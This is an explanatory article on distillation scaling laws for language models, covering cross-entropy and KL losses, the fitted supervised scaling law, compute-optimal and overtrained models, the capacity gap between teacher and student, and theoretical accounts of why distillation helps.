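# Distillation scaling laws: how a student model's quality depends on its teacher, its size and the compute spent

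## What distillation is and what a scaling law predicts

Knowledge distillation is a way of training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and the developer wants as much of its ability as possible in a student that takes less compute to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form. Language-model developers have since used it on a large scale. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemma, Minitron and Apple's AFM among the model families that performed better with a teacher than without one, and cites another team that found the opposite.

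A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. It predicts how good a model will be, mainly from its size and the amount of text it trained on, so a developer can use cheap runs to plan an expensive one. A distillation scaling law predicts how good a student will be, so it also has to take the teacher into account.

### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training compares the probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make that token more probable.

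The penalty at one position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true token. It is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The average penalty over held-out text, which the model did not train on, is called the cross-entropy, or the loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

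A developer can lower a model's loss by adding parameters (N) or training tokens (D). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss depends mostly on these two and the computation they require, and little on details of the model's shape such as depth and width. They also found diminishing returns from increasing either N or D alone.

### One token under two targets

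In a simple example, the vocabulary has three words, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", and the text is "the cat slept on the mat". When predicting the last word, a half-trained student gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

In supervised training, which uses real text and no teacher, the target is (1, 0, 0). Cross-entropy multiplies each target probability by −ln of the student's probability and adds the results. Only the first term is nonzero, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693.

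In full-distribution distillation the teacher's probabilities replace that target. If the teacher gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the student's loss is

0.6 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 1.204 = 1.019.

The larger number does not mean a worse student, because this loss includes the teacher's own entropy, which training the student cannot change. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the loss as the sum of that entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. The entropy, 0.898 in the example, reflects the teacher's uncertainty about the next word and is the lowest loss any student can reach. The divergence, the other 0.121, measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

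What the teacher contributes is easier to see in the corrections than in the totals. A training step pushes each score in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability:

| | mat | sofa | roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Target from the real text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting push on the score | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Target from the teacher | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
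| Resulting push on the score | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Training on the real text lowers the probability the student gives to "sofa", although cats do sleep on sofas, while training on the teacher's target raises it. The student would learn the same thing from many similar sentences of real text, but it can learn it from a single teacher distribution. Hinton and colleagues point out that an image classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. They say the ratios between such small probabilities carry much of what the teacher has learned.

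KL divergence is not symmetric. In the example, it is 0.121 from teacher to student (the "forward" version) and 0.157 from student to teacher (the "reverse" version). The reverse version penalises a student most for giving high probability to words that the teacher gives low probability. When Busbridge and colleagues distilled a teacher of 1.82 billion parameters into a student of 546 million, the student's loss on real text was 2.42 with the forward version and 2.70 with the reverse.

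Two settings recur in the literature. The first is temperature, a number T that divides every score before the softmax. Raising it flattens the distribution: at T = 2 the teacher's (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.47, 0.33, 0.19), so the unlikely words count for more. Student and teacher use the same T during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. A higher temperature shrinks the corrections by a factor of about T², so the usual loss multiplies them by T² to compensate. Hinton and colleagues, classifying handwritten digits, found that every temperature above 8 worked about equally well for a reasonably large student, and that a very small one did best between 2.5 and 4. The best temperature seems to be lower for language. Busbridge and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 10 and got the best students at T = 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. They suggest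 that because a sentence has many valid continuations, the teacher's unaltered distribution already contains the ambiguity a student should learn.

The other setting is the mixing weight, λ, the share of the training objective that goes to matching the teacher:

loss = (1 − λ) × loss on the real token + λ × loss against the teacher.

At λ = 0 this is supervised training, and at λ = 1 it is pure distillation. At λ = 0.5, with T = 1, the loss in the example is 0.856, which equals the loss against a blended target of (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small weight on the true labels. Busbridge and colleagues found that the student's loss was nearly flat for any λ above 0.5. Lower values helped only when the teacher was particularly weak, and they used λ = 1 for their main experiments.

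### Who writes the text, and what the student sees

"Distillation" now covers several procedures, and a result about one need not hold for another.

| | Who writes the training text | What the student sees at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | People, for the most part | The token that came next |
| Full-distribution distillation | Usually people | The teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary |
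| Text distillation | The teacher | The token the teacher wrote |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's score for the student's token, or its whole distribution |

Full-distribution distillation needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. With the 32,168-token vocabulary that Busbridge and colleagues used, storing these probabilities takes about 129 kilobytes per position. Keeping only the 128 largest saves nearly all of that space. Doing so raised the students' loss by 0.11 nats when they trained on the teacher alone, and by almost nothing when real text made up 30 percent of the objective.

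Text distillation, or sequence-level distillation, needs only the text the teacher writes. In the example, a teacher that samples from its probabilities writes "mat" six times in ten, "sofa" three times and "roof" once, so the average target over many samples is the same as before, with more noise. A teacher that always writes its most likely word gives a different target, (1, 0, 0), which loses the information about "sofa". Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to carry over to text distillation but did not test this.

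On-policy distillation addresses a mismatch between training and use in the other methods. A student trained on text written by people or by the teacher always continues from competent text, but in use it continues from its own text, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's original solution doesn't show how to continue from that step, so on-policy distillation runs the teacher on the student's flawed text instead.

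### The supervised scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues write the law for training without a teacher as

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where L is the loss on held-out text. They fitted the other six quantities to 73 runs on English web text and got E = 1.220, A = 3355, B = 18186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452. N leaves out the parameters that store the vocabulary, which gives a cleaner fit.

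E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data, since even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which of several reasonable words a writer chose. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies it with the entropy of natural text. In practice, E is a constant fitted to the losses of training runs. Its value is uncertain because no run comes close to this minimum loss, so a lower E with a different γ can fit the data about as well.

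The term A/N^α accounts for the model's finite size. It shrinks as N grows, at a rate set by α. With α = 0.408, doubling the parameters cuts the term by about a quarter. B/D^β accounts for finite data in the same way. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the two terms are 0.714 and 0.661, and the predicted loss is 2.37. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.07. More text alone cannot bring it below 2.08 for this model, because the first term depends only on N.

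The outer exponent γ lets the effect of extra data depend on model size. Hoffmann and colleagues set it to 1, so the size and data terms add, and another billion tokens lowers the predicted loss equally for small and large models. With γ = 0.452, extra data helps larger models more. Going from 20 to 40 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.067 for a one-billion-parameter model and by 0.084 for a ten-billion-parameter model.

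Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence for this interaction in *Skaling*, where they fitted both versions of the law to two large sets of training runs. The additive law predicted well in the middle of the range but poorly where N and D were most out of proportion. Letting the exponent vary cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3, with fitted values between 0.31 and 0.45. But on code, and on the original measurements of Hoffmann and colleagues, the fitted exponent was 0.77 to 0.90 and the additive law did about as well. The cases where N and D are out of proportion matter a good deal for distillation, because the typical student is a small model trained on a lot of data.

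### Twenty tokens per parameter

Increasing a model's parameters (N) or its training tokens (D) takes more computation, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Running a model on one token takes about 2N FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and takes about 4N FLOPs. The total is about 6N FLOPs per training token, or 6ND for a whole run. This estimate ignores some of the computation used to attend to earlier text, so Busbridge and colleagues use a corrected version for small models with long inputs.

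For a fixed compute budget, then, N × D is fixed, and the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one with the lowest loss. At that split, using one percent more parameters and one percent fewer tokens barely changes the loss, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. γ does not affect this condition because it applies only to the sum of the two terms. With the fitted values above, a one-billion-parameter model meets the condition at about 19 billion tokens.

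The rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every measure.

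This well-known ratio of tokens to parameters is not firmly established. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the optimum at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on different data. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the optimal number of bytes of text per parameter stays steady, so the optimal number of tokens depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Videau and colleagues found that the best ratio fell as compute increased in one set of runs, but their fit to the other set implied that it should rise.

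Developers of small models ignore the rule anyway, with good reason, because it counts only the compute used in training. By the fitted law, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens reaches a loss of 2.16. A compute-optimal model reaches the same loss with about 2.9 billion parameters and 58 billion tokens. It takes a third of the training compute, but then needs 2.9 times as much compute for every token it processes in use. After some 520 billion tokens of use, the smaller model's savings make up for its extra training compute. Training a model on far more tokens than is compute-optimal is called overtraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that if users will draw many answers from a model for each question, the best choice moves further towards small, overtrained models.

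Developers have gone far in this direction. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues examined 257 base models, meaning models not yet trained further on tasks or instructions. Among those that use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below one billion parameters, 1,040 for those between one and ten billion, and 210 for those between ten and a hundred billion. At such ratios extra text lowers the loss very little, so a teacher is attractive as a way to reach the same loss with less compute.

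### What a teacher changes

Most of the formula may change when the student learns from a teacher instead of the real text. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the teacher's loss on held-out text, L_T, so E may no longer be the lowest loss the student can reach. A full distribution for each token carries more information than the token alone, so B and β may change. Distillation also adds compute, about 2 FLOPs per teacher parameter for every token the teacher scores, plus the compute to train the teacher if it hasn't already been trained.

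The teacher also has its own size and training history, which could increase the law's inputs from two to four. Experiments have repeatedly found a capacity gap, a point beyond which a better teacher produces a worse student. A distillation law therefore has to add a description of the teacher to L(N, D). This requires finding out how few numbers can describe the teacher and whether increasing each one raises or lowers the student's loss.

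## From 2006 to 2024: how a stronger teacher was found to make a worse student

### Small models that imitate ensembles

Distillation began as a way to get the accuracy of an ensemble from one small model. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, which usually makes it more accurate than any one of them but takes several times the computation. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted that accuracy on devices with little storage or computing power, such as handheld computers and hearing aids. They ran unlabelled data through an ensemble, recorded its scores and trained a small model to reproduce them, usually with little loss of accuracy. Some of their neural networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate.

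In 2015 Hinton and colleagues tested their version of the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on the labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had none of the usual safeguards against overfitting.

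They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified most of the 3s in the test set correctly. After they raised its built-in preference for that digit, by an amount chosen on the test set, it got 98.6 percent of them right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. In speech recognition, they distilled ten models of about 85 million parameters each into one model of that size. The ensemble classified 61.1 percent of short audio frames correctly and the student 60.8 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for a single model trained on labels.

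Hinton and colleagues argued that a small model trained to generalise like a large one will typically do better than a small model trained in the normal way. Their experiments gave each student only one teacher, so they did not test whether a better teacher makes a better student, though that was easy to assume from their argument.

### The capacity gap

*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) kept the student fixed and changed the teacher. The student was an image classifier with two convolutional layers, and the teachers had four, six, eight or ten. The data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Larger teachers were more accurate, but as the teacher grew, the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell.

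When a stronger teacher produces a worse student, the effect is called the capacity gap, after its suspected cause, which is that the student is too small to imitate a much larger network. The student is worse than it would have been with a weaker teacher, but may still be better than it would have been with no teacher.

To get round the gap, Mirzadeh and colleagues distilled the large teacher into a mid-sized model, which they called a teacher assistant, and then distilled the assistant into the student. On CIFAR-10, the two-layer student classified 70.2 percent of test images correctly with no teacher, 72.6 percent with the ten-layer teacher and 73.5 percent with a four-layer assistant in between. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the corresponding figures for a different student were 65.2, 66.6 and 67.4 percent. In their other three comparisons,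 the assistant added only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Each figure is the best test score from 120 trials with different training settings, so differences that small are weak evidence. The best assistant tended to be about halfway between student and teacher in accuracy, not in number of layers.

Later the same year, Cho and Hariharan (2019) published more detailed measurements in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*. They paired one of their CIFAR-10 students, which had 0.17 million parameters, with teachers of up to 11 million. A teacher's full training took 200 epochs, or passes through the training images.

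| Teacher's parameters (millions) | Teacher's error (%) | Student's error (%) | Student's error when the teacher stopped after 65 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 8.75 | – |
| 0.17 | 8.75 | 8.18 | – |
| 0.69 | 6.27 | 7.61 | – |
| 1.55 | 5.34 | 7.68 | 7.50 |
| 2.74 | 4.96 | 7.73 | 7.61 |
| 6.17 | 4.53 | 7.93 | 7.59 |
| 10.96 | 4.41 | 8.03 | 7.48 |

The student did better with any of the teachers than with none, but the best fully trained teacher was only four times the student's size. The student's errors are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.26 points, so neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart. The rise in error from 7.61 to 8.03 is fairly clear.

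The last column shows the effect of the remedy Cho and Hariharan recommended, which was to stop training the teacher early. When they stopped the largest teacher after 65 epochs, its own error rose from 4.41 to 5.27 percent, but the student's fell from 8.03 to 7.48. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-100 with teachers trained for between 40 and 200 epochs. The teacher trained for 80 epochs produced the best student, even though the teachers trained for longer showed no overfitting.

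Distillation did worse on ImageNet. A ResNet18 student, with 11.7 million parameters, had an error of 30.24 percent when trained without a teacher. With three successively larger teachers, whose own errors were 30.24, 26.70 and 23.85 percent, the student's error rose to 30.57, 30.79 and 30.95 percent, so the most accurate teacher produced the worst student. Cho and Hariharan noticed that the teacher helped early in the student's training and hurt towards the end, so they stopped using it partway through and finished training on the labels alone. This lowered the error to between 29.01 and 29.45 percent, better than with no teacher. Larger teachers still produced worse students, and the best result came from a teacher the same size as the student.

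They also tried distilling in two steps, through a middle-sized model, but this did not help. Distilling the 11-million-parameter teacher into a 1.55-million-parameter model, and that model into the student, gave an error of 7.99 percent, almost the same as using the large teacher directly. A 1.55-million-parameter teacher trained in the ordinary way gave a lower error, 7.68 percent. A developer who could train a middle-sized teacher therefore had little reason to start from a larger one.

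### Imperfect copies and very long training

The small CIFAR-10 student disagreed even with its better teachers, giving a different answer from the 1.55-million-parameter teacher on 6.3 percent of test images and from the 11-million-parameter teacher on 7.0 percent. Stanton and colleagues studied this mismatch in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). They separated two measures that earlier work had often conflated: fidelity, which is how closely the student matches the teacher, and generalisation, which is how well the student does on new data. High fidelity was extremely difficult to reach, whatever they changed in the training, but students often generalised well without it.

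If a student can improve without closely copying its teacher, the teacher's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how much the student will gain. But close copying does seem to matter when data are scarce. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) examined students with the same design as their teachers and found that, on small datasets, those that agreed more with the teacher also gained more from it, though agreement was never complete.

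Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, thought that students usually fell short because their training was too brief and their targets were badly matched to their inputs. Developers normally crop each training image at random to show the student many versions of it. To save compute, they often run the teacher only once per image and reuse its answer for every crop. Beyer and colleagues instead gave the teacher and the student the same crop every time, which they called consistent teaching. They also blended pairs of images to create more inputs for comparing the student with the teacher, and trained the student for far longer than usual, which they called patience.

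Their student was a ResNet-50, and their teacher took about ten times as much compute to run and reached 83.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet. The student reached 80.30 percent after 300 epochs, 81.54 after 1,200, 82.18 after 4,800 and 82.31 after 9,600. When the teacher's answers were reused, the student began to overfit after about 600 epochs. Training on labels for as long also caused overfitting. On four smaller datasets, the student always matched the teacher eventually, and it did not overfit even after a million epochs.

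These experiments showed no sign of a capacity gap. When Beyer and colleagues gave the teacher sharper images, which raised its accuracy to 83.7 percent, the student did better at every length of training and ended at 82.64 percent. With an average of the two teachers, the student reached 82.82 percent. Cho and Hariharan had trained a smaller student for much less time and used real labels alongside the teacher, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that when a better teacher starts to hurt the student depends on how the student trains, as well as on the sizes of the two models.

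Patience meant 32 times as much training, from 300 to 9,600 epochs, for a gain of two points of accuracy. Consistent teaching also requires the teacher to process every new crop. When the teacher needed ten times as much compute to run as the student, this took most of the compute. It was also unclear what patience would mean for a language model, which normally trains on fresh text instead of thousands of versions of the same images. Busbridge and colleagues later reported a conflicting result for language models.

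Beyer and colleagues also trained students on images unrelated to the task. A student that saw only photographs of food, paired with the teacher's probabilities for 37 breeds of pet, learned to identify the breeds with roughly 30 percent accuracy. Guessing would give about 3 percent.

### A rule for language models

The same pattern soon turned up in language models. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) describes it in distilling BERT, an early language model, and calls it "large teacher, poor student". This made finding the best teacher expensive for developers, because the obvious way was to try several, and each trial required a full distillation run.

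Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, looked for a rule that would make those trials unnecessary. They used ten teachers from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They made each student by pruning, which means removing the parts of a trained network that contribute least, and then distilled the original model into what remained. The training text came to 3.9 billion tokens, and the real text and the teacher had equal weight in the objective. For each student size there was a best teacher size, and the two were proportional:

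best teacher size ≈ 2.5 × student size.

A straight line fitted the points almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. It implies that a 3-billion-parameter student needs a teacher of about 7.5 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction by distilling larger models into 3-billion-parameter students, using 126 billion tokens. The table gives the students' scores on exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (DROP), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

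| Teacher | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 | 22.5 | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.8 | 18.9 | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26.9 | 19.0 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7 | 30.5 | 10.4 | 18.5 |

Among the Llama 2 teachers, the smallest produced the best student, as the rule predicts. The student's mathematics score with the 70B teacher was less than half its score with the 7B teacher. The MMLU scores add little evidence, because guessing gives a score of 25.

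Pruning makes the rule hard to interpret. Cutting a 7B model to 3 billion parameters removes a little over half of it, while cutting a 70B model to the same size removes 96 percent. A student of the larger teacher therefore starts far more damaged, and the factor of 2.5 may partly reflect how much of a network can be cut away before it stops working. The near-perfect line is also less surprising than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues found that removing about 60 percent of the teacher was best throughout, and a student with 40 percent of its teacher's parameters has a teacher 2.5 times its size.

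The last row of the table also shows that two teachers of similar size can produce quite different students. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Llama 2 7B, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, and its student did better on all four tests. A rule based on size alone cannot predict this difference. The 2025 law uses the teacher's loss instead.

### Distillation during pretraining

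Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, avoided the complication of pruning by training their students from scratch. Their teachers were two GLM-4 models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. Each student trained on 100 billion tokens and then on instructions. The scores below are averages over eight English and Chinese tests.

| Student's parameters | No teacher | 9B teacher | 32B teacher |
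|---|---|---|---|
| 330 million | 32.6 | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| 670 million | 33.6 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| 1.9 billion | 37.7 | 38.3 | 37.9 |
| 3.8 billion | 42.0 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| 6.8 billion | 44.9 | 48.0 | 47.4 |

The larger teacher was worse for four of the five students, and the smallest student did best with no teacher at all. Peng and colleagues concluded that distillation works when the student is at least about a tenth of the teacher's size, but many of the differences are too small to support a precise threshold. When the team varied only how many of the teacher's probabilities they kept, the 1.9-billion-parameter student scored from 38.1 to 39.6 with no clear trend, so gaps of half a point may be noise. The two-point difference between teachers for the 3.8-billion-parameter student is more convincing.

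The training recipe mattered more than the choice between these two teachers. With a fixed mixing weight, the 1.9-billion-parameter student did best at 0.9, scoring 39.1, compared with 38.3 when it used the teacher's probabilities alone. It scored 40.7 when Peng and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 1 early in training, held it there and returned it to 0 at the end, with a learning rate that followed a similar path. Replacing the 9B teacher with the 32B one changed the score by only 0.4. When one teacher produces a better student than another in an experiment, the reason may therefore be that the recipe suits that teacher better.

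Peng and colleagues also trained a new 9B teacher and saved its probabilities during training, so that the developer doesn't have to run the teacher again later. A student trained on the probabilities from the first 100 billion tokens scored 29.8, far below the 37.7 it would have scored without a teacher. With probabilities from the last 100 billion of the teacher's 400 billion training tokens, the student scored 36.3. It matched supervised training only when the teacher's share of the objective was reduced to a tenth. The unfinished teacher was clearly worse than the finished one here, although unfinished teachers had been better for image classifiers.

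The benefit persisted with longer training. After 500 billion tokens, the 3.8-billion-parameter student scored 53.7 with the 9B teacher and 50.2 without it.

By then developers were using distillation in models they released. *Gemma 2* (2024), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes distilling models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on 2 and 8 trillion tokens respectively, to get more out of the available text. In a test on 500 billion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. With the same teacher, distillation lowered perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, from 23 to 21 for a student of 200 million parameters and from 17 to 15 for one of a billion. These are reductions in loss of about 0.09 and 0.13 nats. The smallest student benefited from a teacher 35 times its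 size, but the test could not show whether a smaller teacher would have been better.

Minitron, a family of models made by pruning larger ones, also relied on distillation. Peng and colleagues observed that the reports on Gemma 2, Minitron and Apple's AFM gave few details of how the developers used it. In their 2024 work on MobileLLM, a family of small models for phones, however, Liu and colleagues found that their models did no better with a teacher than without one.

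A developer planning a 3-billion-parameter student at the end of 2024 would have found little agreement on which teacher to use. Zhang and colleagues' rule suggested a teacher with about 7.5 billion parameters, while Peng and colleagues' threshold allowed up to 30 billion. The image experiments supported either a teacher no larger than the student or the best teacher available, depending on how long the student would train.

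It was also unclear whether to use a teacher at all. Peng and colleagues and the Gemma Team compared models trained on the same number of tokens, without counting the teacher's compute. In the Gemma test, training the 2-billion-parameter student takes about 12 billion FLOPs per token, and running the 7-billion-parameter teacher adds another 14 billion. With the same total compute, the student could have trained without a teacher on nearly 1.1 trillion tokens instead of 500 billion. If the developer also had to train the teacher, training it on only 20 tokens per parameter would take about as much compute as training the student without a teacher on 500 billion tokens. Neither team tested whether a student trained without a teacher would have been as good if it had received all of that extra compute.

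## Mathematical explanations of why distillation helps and when a stronger teacher hurts

Theorists have tried to explain why a student learns better from a teacher's probabilities than from real labels, and why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Most of their proofs concern models far simpler than a language model, such as linear regression, where they can calculate the student's error exactly.

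### Less noise in the targets

A text shows only one next word at each position, although the writer could reasonably have chosen others. *Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) treats a training label, such as that word, as a random draw from unknown true probabilities. Training should lower the student's average loss over all the words that might have come next, but one observed word gives only a noisy estimate of that average. A teacher that predicts the true probabilities removes this noise.

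In the example of the sleeping cat, suppose the teacher's probabilities for "mat", "sofa" and "roof" (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) are the true ones. The student's true average loss is then 1.019, and measuring its loss against this teacher always gives that value. With real text, the measured loss depends on which word the writer chose and has a standard deviation of 0.41.

Real teachers are imperfect. If an overconfident one gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the measured loss is 0.856, which is 0.163 too low however many examples are used. Real text is noisy, but the noise averages out, with a typical error of 0.41/√n after n sentences. From the seventh sentence on, real text therefore usually gives a better estimate than this teacher.

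Menon and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. For a given student, R is the true average loss and R̃ is the loss measured against the teacher on N examples. The expected squared difference between them is at most

V/N + C × (average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones)²

where V is the variance of the measured loss from one example to the next and C is a constant. The distance has two sources: the teacher's bias, and its variance, which is how much its probabilities would change if it had learned from a different sample of data. As N grows, V/N vanishes but the teacher's error remains, so a teacher should help most when the student has little data. In their simulations with a perfect teacher, the benefit was indeed greatest for small training sets and for classes that overlapped heavily.

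This gives one explanation of the capacity gap. A classifier can become more accurate while its probabilities get worse, because it grows overconfident. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into an 8-layer student. The teacher's accuracy kept rising with depth, but beyond 14 layers its loss on test images rose too, and the students got worse. In a revised version of the paper, *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (2021), they isolated the cause by distorting a teacher's probabilities without changing its accuracy, and found that the undistorted teacher produced the best student. They acknowledge that their bound may be loose and that it is not a lower bound, so it does not prove that a teacher with poor probabilities must produce a poor student.

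The explanation works less well for language models. A teacher with a lower loss on held-out text has probabilities closer to the true ones, as measured by KL divergence. Yet Busbridge and colleagues found that such a teacher can still produce a worse student, probably because of the student's limits as well as the teacher's errors.

The argument about noise seems to carry over to generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) study a teacher that uses all the input features and has learned the best possible weights, and a student that can use only some of the features. They prove that the student eventually reaches the same weights whether it trains on real labels or on the teacher's predictions. Simplifying the truth to what the teacher can represent, and then to what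 the student can represent, gives the same result as simplifying it directly to what the student can represent.

The teacher changes how fast the student learns. The noise in the student's updates comes partly from the randomness of the labels and partly from the features the student lacks, and the teacher removes only the first. If label randomness makes up three quarters of the variance, a student late in training needs about a quarter as many steps to reach the same precision. The teacher barely helps when the labels are nearly certain, because they then add little noise.

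Xie and colleagues tested this on language models by sorting web text into subsets by how uncertain a model was about the next token. They trained a GPT-2 small student on each subset, with and without a GPT-2 medium teacher. With the teacher, the student reached the same loss in fewer steps on every subset, and the saving was largest where the next token was least predictable. They chose the learning rate that suited training without a teacher, so that choice did not favour distillation. However, they counted only the student's steps, not the teacher's compute.

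Their account would explain why Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation's advantage disappeared when students had enough data. It may not hold for every classifier, though. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) confirms that teachers closer to the true probabilities make the student's training less noisy, but also reports higher final accuracy.

### When a teacher beats the true labels

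Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, found a benefit of distillation that does not depend on removing noise. They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. Their student has more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and it uses the set whose weights are smallest overall. This shrinks the weights below their true values, slightly for features that vary a lot between examples and severely for features that hardly vary.

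The best teacher for such a student compensates by giving wrong answers in a useful way. It exaggerates the strong features, which the student will shrink, and plays down the weak ones, which the student cannot learn well and which disturb its estimates of the others. In a case where the variance of feature number i is proportional to 1/i² and there are very many features, the formula of Ildiz and colleagues gives the following adjustments:

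| Reduction in the weight under ordinary training | Factor by which the best teacher multiplies the true weight |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.12 |

With 200 examples, this teacher overweights about the first 127 features and underweights the rest. Even a teacher that has the true weights for about the first 198 features and ignores the rest produces a better student than the true labels do. Ildiz and colleagues call this second teacher weak because it uses fewer features than its student. The teacher's labels carry as much random noise as the true ones, so the gain does not come from the effect that Menon and colleagues described.

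However, the gain is a constant factor. When the feature variances and their contributions to the answer both decrease as power laws, the error falls with the number of examples, n, at the same rate with the best teacher as with true labels. In the main example, the error is proportional to 1/√n in both cases, so halving it takes four times as much data.

A real teacher may not provide even this gain, because constructing the best one requires knowing the true weights. When Ildiz and colleagues trained a large image classifier on the predictions of three small ones, it did better than its teachers but worse than when it trained on the true labels. They attribute the shortfall to the teachers not selecting features as the theory requires. They also prove that no teacher can beat the true labels when the student has more examples than features. Small language models now train on hundreds or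 thousands of tokens per parameter, so this mechanism may offer them little, although comparing tokens to parameters is only a rough analogy for comparing examples to features.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, study models with fixed random features and a penalty on large weights. They show that if the teacher's penalty or size is badly chosen, a well-tuned student's error can fall faster with data than the teacher's. In some cases the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the teacher's does not fall at all. If the teacher is well tuned, the student cannot improve on its rate. This doesn't contradict Ildiz and colleagues, who compared the student with one trained on true labels, not with its teacher. In a related model, Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong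 Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find conditions under which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, and others under which the student does not improve on the teacher.

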